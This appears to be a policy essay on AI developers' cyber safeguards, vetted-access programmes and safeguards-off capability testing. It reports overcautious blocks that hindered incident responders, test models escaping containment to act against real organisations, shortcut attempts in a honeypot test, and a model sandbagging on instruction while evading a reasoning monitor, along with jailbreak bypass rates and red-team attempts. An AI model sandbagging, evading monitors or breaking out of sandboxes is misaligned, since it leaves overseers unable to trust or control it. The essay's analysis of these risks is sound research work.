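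Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, although it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quoted Anthropic's estimate of about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, but that figure does not show how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes. Some boundaries are still unclear to users. Anthropic's July list counted taking malware apart to study it as a benign use, but a later Anthropic help page warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

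The best-known case arose in July, when Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models but did not yet know where it came from. Its staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff had tried a model from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name.

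The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours, and they estimated that it would usually take days. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Some responders might prefer that arrangement even if every commercial provider gave them access.

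In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), the security chief of the company Noma Security attributed the problem to the lack of a verified route for incident responders, not to the safeguards themselves. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the incident. Such access will help the next victim only if it is arranged beforehand, since a company under attack can't wait for an identity check. Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house.

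### The objection from open-weight models

Criminals could download GLM-5.2, just as Hugging Face could. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed that powerful hacking ability can no longer be reserved for people with good intentions, and he took the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies to hold the same view. On this view, restrictions on commercial models inconvenience defenders, while attackers can simply use other models.

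There is good evidence that open-weight models have few effective restrictions. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Better training by Z.ai, the model's developer, would not fully solve this, because people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on control over access, which a developer permanently loses once it publishes the weights.

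The objection is weaker when it comes to ability. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The gap can look smaller on individual benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which measures exploit writing, so attackers still can't download the newest ability in that area.

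The gap may not stay the same size. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before its July estimate of 4 to 7 months, and cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps by closed ones. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, but two weeks is very little time to repair the software that such a model could attack.

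A lag of six or seven months is more useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before a similar ability becomes available without safeguards. This is a good reply to the claim that restrictions are pointless, but it only works if defenders can use those models during the lag. If a safeguard blocks the clinic's engineer for those six months, she loses the time she was supposed to have to prepare. The case for restricting ordinary accounts therefore depends heavily on how many defenders can get wider access.

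It also suggests that developers should relax particular restrictions as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic already takes a similar approach to finding flaws, aiming to block only what other widely available models cannot do. Its jailbreak scale similarly gives a score of zero to help in finding a famous old flaw that every scanner detects. If a developer keeps a restriction long after attackers can download the same ability, the restriction mostly hinders defenders. Attackers would still have to pay for computers to run the downloaded model, but AISI's estimates suggest that this is a modest obstacle. It estimated that a long attack simulation would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

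Even if defenders use their lead over open-weight models to fix flaws, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. A six-month lead gives no protection in this situation, because an attacker needs only enough ability to work backwards from the fix. This will happen more often as defenders fix more flaws with frontier models, unless software makers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

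## How vetted users get wider access

If Astra or Fable 5 refuses the clinic's engineer, she can apply for trusted access, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer in some form. A vetted user could still turn dishonest or have her account stolen, so developers attach security and monitoring conditions to this access.

### How an application works

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, individuals need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number.

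The lowest of the three tiers, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The engineer could probably confirm the clinic's flaw with this access. Developing exploits or attacking systems with permission requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks.

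Applicants for higher tiers must provide more evidence. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own attack team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, and applicants must explain what they couldn't do with Red Team Access.

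Anthropic can still reject an honest applicant. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed several reasons, including that the organisation's main business is not cyber defence, or that someone could legally compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or repurpose it.

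Approved customers often have to take a further step to get wider access. Administrators of Anthropic's larger business accounts must assign it to particular staff or projects. OpenAI's wider permissions are off by default, and users must turn them on for each request that needs them. An approved company's everyday use can therefore stay under the ordinary safeguards, which limits the damage a careless employee can do.

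### From OpenAI's pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, giving verified users of GPT-5.3-Codex more freedom for security work. It also ran a separate, invitation-only scheme for people who needed more permissive models. Approved users still could not steal data, create malware or run unauthorised tests.

The trade publication TechInformed reported that on 14 April OpenAI announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the higher tiers would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive tasks such as working out how a program functions without its source code. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers, because a more permissive model raised greater concerns about misuse.

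On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the automated filters that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the model's refusal training in place. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and perform better on specialised hacking tasks.

The two kinds of safeguard affect different work. In a test reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. Sol completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. For these requests, the obstacle was almost entirely the model's own training. Blue should make a larger difference to tasks such as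 incident response, where a filter may block work that Sol itself would not refuse.

The Cyber models are more willing to help but not better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding unknown flaws. It did worse than Sol on another internal test, which OpenAI attributed partly to its shorter vulnerability reports. It also scored lower than Sol on the standard version of ExploitBench. A defender who doesn't need the extra permissions may therefore be no worse off with the general model.

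In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber. To use it, an organisation needs Red access, a separate approval, and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. Among the newest general models, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An independent researcher without Red therefore gets only part of the lead over attackers that restricted access is supposed to provide.

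### Glasswing and the Fable and Mythos split

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers obtained similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public.

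In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model publicly.

A week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model anyway, in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 went to the public with cyber safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to approved partners with some of them lifted. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise enough, and Fable 5's wide safety margin suggests that it accepted less precision. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the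 same underlying model, so vetted customers and the public can use the same model with different safeguards.

US export controls took Mythos 5 offline for a time in June. On 6 October Anthropic merged its two access schemes and moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access. All three tiers now include Mythos models, so a freelance researcher with Defense Access can use a more recent Mythos than the one Anthropic reserved for selected organisations in April. The researcher gets the same model as a Glasswing member but fewer permissions. OpenAI, by contrast, varies both the models and the permissions from tier to tier.

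### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's nearest equivalent is the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access to the company's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners. Google had already introduced a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presents the model as a fast way for defenders to find, confirm and patch flaws.

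Fairwind opened in September and became the first route to Google's new frontier models. On 1 October, vetted defenders received Gemini 4 Argon without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They were also the first to receive Gemini 4 Carbon, on 29 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

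Google opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses 12 days later, on 10 November. That is a short head start for anyone who has to find flaws, write fixes and get customers to install them. But Google also has a version with enhanced hacking ability, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reported plans to give Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure early access to it.

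### The programmes in early December 2026

| Programme and tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Identity check, paid plan and physical security key for individuals |
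| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber for penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest specialised hacking model | Verified security setup, with programming access only from approved network addresses |
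| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response and validation of flaws | Identity check and multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users, proof of competence, background checks and limits on outbound network traffic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that attack critical systems with permission | Tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users, review with the US government and managed devices |
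| Google, Fairwind Program | Governments and trusted partners | Early access to Google's cyber defence tools and frontier models | Vetting by Google |

A stolen account is more valuable to a criminal if the developer has already relaxed its safeguards. Login requirements for vetted users are becoming stricter. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. OpenAI introduced its own physical key requirement in the autumn and gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

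### Limits, monitoring and withdrawal

Some requests are banned in every tier. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in all three of its tiers, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits dual-use work that a user carries out with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission granted. A user with permission to run a penetration test on a clinic's server therefore can't run the same test on its supplier's server unless that is also authorized. Both companies rely heavily on what users attest and on checks afterwards.

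Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. This can be a problem for a hospital or bank that doesn't want another company to hold its code and security findings. Some eligible customers can already use the models without having their data retained. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would store the data in the customer's own infrastructure and run automated safety checks there.

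Under its April plan, TechInformed reported, OpenAI wants to be able to respond to abuse by tightening blocking, requiring a new login, reducing a user's quota, moving the account to a lower tier or removing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation on Anthropic's programming platform that exceeds the number of users for its tier automatically loses the access in every project until it is back within the limit.

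### Help without direct access to the model

A small clinic may not have anyone who can run an AI agent safely, even with permission. Anthropic offers some customers the results of a Mythos model without letting them give it instructions. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes for a person to review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that this carries much less risk, because a malicious user can't steer the model towards an attack. This suits routine scans better than an investigation like Hugging Face's, where responders had to follow unexpected evidence.

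Another route is through security companies. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved firms build Daybreak models into their products and services. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the security company's staff operate the model and the customer receives only reviewed results. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid approved users from passing their access to customers without permission.

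These firms can reach schools, water utilities and small hospitals, but an attacker who compromises one may reach many of its customers. TechInformed noted that attackers already exploit the remote management tools that such firms use. Exploitation of these tools was the largest threat campaign against customers' computers in data from the security vendor Guardz, accounting for 26% of detections. A provider with a permissive model would be an even more attractive target.

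Cost is a further barrier. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic has also created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

### Customers and evaluators run similar risks

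Vetting the customer does not prevent misaligned actions by the model. Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that both evaluators and some early access partners work with reduced cyber safeguards. The two groups sometimes use the same model. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI for testing within days of offering it to selected defenders, as it announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

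Anthropic suggested that evaluations are especially risky because they reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and because evaluators may run them thousands of times. But penetration tests also reward persistence, and Glasswing partners also used Mythos Preview on a large scale. A partner's agent may work close to live systems and real passwords, whereas an evaluation is supposed to use artificial targets. The partner has permission to test its own network, so some mistakes would harm only the organisation that accepted the risk. However, an agent that strays into a supplier's or customer's systems could harm organisations that did not accept it.

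Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to rules on isolation, instructions and monitoring. In August it said it was developing companion practices for partners that have Mythos 5, and promised to share more soon. It does not appear to have published them by early December.

The October access rules address some of the same issues. Organisations with Red Team Access must use devices they control, run background checks and restrict outbound network traffic. Most of these measures protect against thieves and dishonest employees. The network restrictions could also contain an agent that strays from its task, if the organisation applies them to the machines where its agents run.

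OpenAI has been more explicit with its customers. When it launched Daybreak's two tiers, it acknowledged that reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advised customers to keep agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, test the boundaries of their sandboxes, and specify which systems and actions are authorised. It also strongly encouraged them to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. This is sensible advice, but although customers must pass an identity check, several of the measures that would limit the model itself are only recommended.

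### What the programmes have achieved

There is good evidence that vetted users find many flaws. By early June, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 kernel flaws in a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker greater control of a machine. It also found a serious flaw in V8, which Google then fixed. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of intermittent effort. His comment appeared in OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is weak evidence of typical results.

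Google has also reported that Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how agents built on Carbon proved security guarantees for code from the messaging service Signal. Such a proof can rule out certain flaws, which a search for individual bugs cannot do.

It is less clear how much these discoveries have improved security. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, report it to the right people, write a fix and get users to install it. By June, Anthropic had identified these steps as the bottleneck. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it said Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding more flaws could temporarily increase risk if the volunteers who maintain open-source software receive more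 reports than they can handle.

Some useful work doesn't need a restricted model. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the publicly available Opus 4.8. Those may have been easier flaws than the ones Mythos Preview found, but patching them protects more people than finding severe flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

Much less is public about how well the vetting works. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain when access can be refused or withdrawn, but do not give the number of refused applicants or suspended accounts. With such figures, outsiders could begin to judge whether the checks stop dishonest applicants or mostly turn away honest ones.

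### Who decides which defenders get access

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose its new partners because it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But it also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had only about 200 partners after the expansion.

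Choosing users by their reach favours large companies and can affect competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners. Early access may have helped them protect their customers, but it may also have given them an advantage over smaller rivals.

Organisations outside such a group benefit only if its members share what they learn. Glasswing's original agreements kept findings confidential because partners worried that attackers would target them. In May Anthropic relaxed the terms. According to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms for disclosing flaws responsibly.

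OpenAI has argued for wider access from the start. In its April plan, it rejected both unrestricted release and a system that reserves the best models for a few selected organisations. Attackers already use AI to improve phishing and write malware faster, so making defenders wait leaves them more exposed. OpenAI later said defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". But wider access also means more accounts to steal and more users to monitor, and OpenAI gives its most permissive models to fewer customers. Its disagreement with Anthropic was therefore mainly about how many defenders to trust and how soon, and Anthropic's October expansion has narrowed it further.

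The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described Glasswing as a differential access programme, meaning one that gives selected defenders a capability while withholding it from others. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the growth of AI hacking ability as an urgent national security risk. Governments could lead differential access programmes themselves. A public authority could give priority to a water utility that no developer wants as a customer, and voters could hold the authority to account. But governments also hack other countries' systems and might favour their own agencies or allies over defenders elsewhere.

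Under Specialized Access, a team that tests a foreign country's power grid has to satisfy both Anthropic and a review that involves the US government, though neither the company nor the government is accountable to the people who depend on that grid. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be best suited to this kind of work. Such a body could publish common criteria and hear appeals. For now, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

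## What is switched off in a capability test, and why

Developers relax safeguards for vetted customers so that those customers can do their work, and for evaluators to find out what the model can do. A safeguards-off test is a capability evaluation in which the testers disable some or all of the production safeguards. Because this varies between tests, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were still active.

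### Four configurations

Testing a product as sold, with its safeguards on, measures the hacking ability available to an ordinary customer. For Claude Fable 5.1, that is roughly the ability of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no separate hacking scores for Fable. Such a test can show that the safeguards work, but it shows almost nothing about the newer model's own ability.

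Testers can instead remove the classifiers and monitoring but leave the model's own training in place, as Anthropic did in the tests that led to its 2026 incidents. They then measure what the model is both able and willing to do, because any refusal lowers the score. Developers' wording can obscure this. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, as tested, as having "no safeguards", meaning that it ran without surrounding safeguards but kept its refusal training. In a separate test covering subjects such as illegal drugs and violence, the same underlying model without the production safeguards still gave harmless responses to about 95% of harmful requests.

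Testing a version with reduced cyber refusals removes more of the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in its disclosure of the Hugging Face incident that it had tested such versions without production classifiers to estimate their maximal hacking ability. A score from this configuration should come closer to the model's full hacking ability, but how close is unclear because OpenAI did not report how often these versions still refused.

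A helpful-only model is a version of a model without the training to refuse harmful requests. Its results are the closest available estimate of the model's full ability, and of what a thief could do with an unrestricted copy. OpenAI used one to test whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, because it had trained its ordinary models to refuse much of the relevant work. Helpful-only models are also useful for playing attackers, a role an ordinary model might refuse. In one of Anthropic's safeguard tests, a helpful-only model plays a human attacker and can call on Fable 5.1 up to 400 times to pursue a harmful goal.

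Some published scores come from other configurations. The exploit benchmark results that OpenAI announced for Astra on 1 September, including the perfect score on ExploitBench, reflect the wider permissions of Daybreak Blue, so they overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model. Blue still keeps some safeguards, since OpenAI found that Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5% of the most advanced hacking requests.

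### Why testers remove safeguards

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra therefore gave 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of some of its scores. Leaving out the 16 refusals and evasions here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above OpenAI's threshold.

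These corrections are much less useful in hacking tests. Astra scored 2.4% on proof-of-concept exploits under its default safeguards. If refusals and blocks caused all of its failures, its true ability could be anywhere from 2.4% to 100%. OpenAI learned that it was at least 92% only by relaxing the safeguards.

Testers can sometimes choose questions that a model won't refuse. For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues had no access to unrestricted models, so they used chemistry questions close to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough for models to answer. A substitute like this is harder to find for exploit writing, because the safeguards block the task that testers want to measure.

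Another reason to remove safeguards is that attackers may get past them. OpenAI expects some widely reusable jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. Bowen and colleagues add that customers may be able to retrain a model through a service the developer sells, and that an outsider or employee may steal the model. The developer's classifiers and account checks would not apply to a stolen copy.

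Limits on access can fail too. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's system within days of its limited release. To prepare for such failures, a developer needs to know how much hacking ability an intruder would gain.

Developers also need this information to choose the right safeguards. In one Anthropic test, models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser with some of its protections removed. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but it judged the overall results strong enough to justify extra blocks and a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had tested only Fable 5.1, the scores would have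 been close to those of Opus 4.8, and it might have concluded that the extra blocks were unnecessary. Measuring ability can also show where a safeguard is stricter than necessary, and loosening it would help defenders such as the clinic's engineer.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it responds to dangerous requests with them. Either result could mislead people if a developer published it alone. The authors set out four possible combinations:

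| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous ability without safeguards** | The model is probably safe to release, perhaps even as a download. | The model may be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | The model may be safe as a restricted online service, if the developer protects it from theft and retraining. | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release. |

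Four older models illustrate the argument. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry knowledge, answering 70–75% of the test questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 complied with only 10–15%. A test of ability alone would have missed this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but knew less chemistry, which a test of refusals alone would have missed. The set contained only 39 dangerous requests, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) describes the cut-offs for acceptable risk as arbitrary. The study therefore illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how safe these models were.

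Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations, as well as supporting a safety argument, should help developers prepare for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs to show only that a model can't do anything dangerous or that its safeguards always work. Their reply is convincing for a model like Astra, because OpenAI cannot argue that Astra lacks dangerous ability, and it expects some jailbreaks to succeed.

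In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, but Anthropic reported only the abilities of "low-refusal" versions, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused some requests.

Recent system cards contain much more of this information, but they seldom give results for the same tasks with and without safeguards. OpenAI came close when it compared Astra's performance on defensive work with default safeguards and with Blue access. In biology, it let SecureBio test an ordinary version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. In SecureBio's safeguard test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

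Anthropic published hacking scores for Mythos 5.1 measured without safeguards, and used Opus 4.8 as a guide to Fable 5.1. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of exploit writing, while Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench. Both scores are out of 16, which suggests that they come from the same benchmark. If so, the classifiers, when they work, remove more than half of the newer model's measured ability.

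Anthropic tested the safeguards on different tasks from those it used to measure capability. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions it eventually obtained one with substantial help from another, weaker model. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but it doesn't show how often a determined attacker could recover the ability that Anthropic measured in Mythos 5.1, because the tasks were different.

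### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals use a model to attack servers like the clinic's. When the safeguards hold, 5% of their attempts succeed, since the model still helps with some permitted requests. Without safeguards, 50% would succeed. If one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, the expected success rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

Only a tenth of all attempts get past the safeguards, but those attempts contribute 5 percentage points, more than half of the total.

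When the safeguards hold, attacks succeed 5% of the time with both this model, A, and a weaker model, B. Without the safeguards, attacks with B succeed only 10% of the time.

| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards (invented) | Expected success with model A | Expected success with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.45% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
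| 100% | 50% | 10% |

A developer that tested both models only with working safeguards would find them equally dangerous. They nearly are if 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, but if 50% do, attacks with model A succeed almost four times as often as attacks with the other model. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm a safeguard failure would do.

Measuring ability alone would also be misleading. Suppose a third model, C, has the same 50% success rate as A without safeguards, but its safeguards are weaker, so 30% of attacks succeed even when the safeguards are not bypassed. If one attempt in ten bypasses either model's safeguards, the expected success rate is 32% for C, compared with 9.5% for A.

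Neither measurement gives the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, so developers also have to estimate that. They can do so by attacking the complete product, but the result will depend on the attacker. A beginner might almost never succeed, while someone with a reusable jailbreak might succeed nearly every time. For a thief running a stolen helpful-only model, the share is effectively 100%.

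The calculation also assumes that a jailbroken model performs as well as one tested without safeguards. It may perform worse, so 50% could be too high. For this reason, OpenAI checks how much ability a model loses under a jailbreak when it rates the jailbreak's severity. The 5% figure must come only from attempts in which the safeguards held. If it came from a test in which skilled attackers tried everything they could against the product, it would already include some attempts that got past the safeguards, and the calculation would count those twice.

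### Why conduct in these tests is weak evidence about the product

Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version that is helpful but doesn't refuse. Developers may therefore have to create a separate helpful-only version for testing. That version can differ from the product in more than its refusals. Some helpful-only models agree with users' delusions or express a wish for fewer restrictions, and others still refuse some requests.

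Removing refusals does not always raise a score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. In another, on how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only model scored slightly higher, 0.45 to Astra's 0.42. It therefore makes sense to test both versions and use the higher result, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

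Creating a helpful-only model is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it gets a model that will help with almost anything. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend strictly limiting who can use such models. Their proposal deals mainly with misuse, and they accept that it doesn't address misalignment.

A developer can reply that a capability test measures ability, so the model's conduct doesn't matter. If a helpful-only model writes a working exploit, the ability exists, whether or not the released version would agree to use it. That is a good reply if the only question is whether the exploit works. It also explains why developers are cautious about drawing conclusions from behaviour in these tests. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent attempts to take the forbidden shortcut in its honeypot test did not reflect how the model behaves in normal use. Anthropic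 likewise considered the behaviour in its incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Even in a sealed test, though, a model's conduct can distort its score. Cheating can make the score too high, and deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, can make it too low. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, and removing the safeguards would not solve that problem.

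Anthropic acknowledged that running evaluations without production safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained. If the model can reach a real company's server, an attack on that server does real damage, even if the developer only wanted to measure the model's ability. How much harm the model does may then depend on whether it notices its mistake and stops.

Missing refusal training also can't explain the recklessness that Anthropic later found in its incidents, because those models had kept their safety training. Their behaviour is weak evidence about Fable, whose classifiers would probably have intervened. It is stronger evidence about Mythos, because Anthropic says its safeguards-off results reflect what customers with cybersecurity access can use, which makes the tested configuration close to the product those customers get.

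Because the versions differ, the released model's good conduct, such as Astra's clean record in the honeypot test, might not carry over to a helpful-only version. A developer would need separate evidence that the helpful-only version stays within its authorised scope before giving it hacking tools.

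## What went wrong in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models taking hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. All three had switched off some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's models reached the internet by breaking through a barrier, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI had given its models a connection on purpose.

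### OpenAI's test setup

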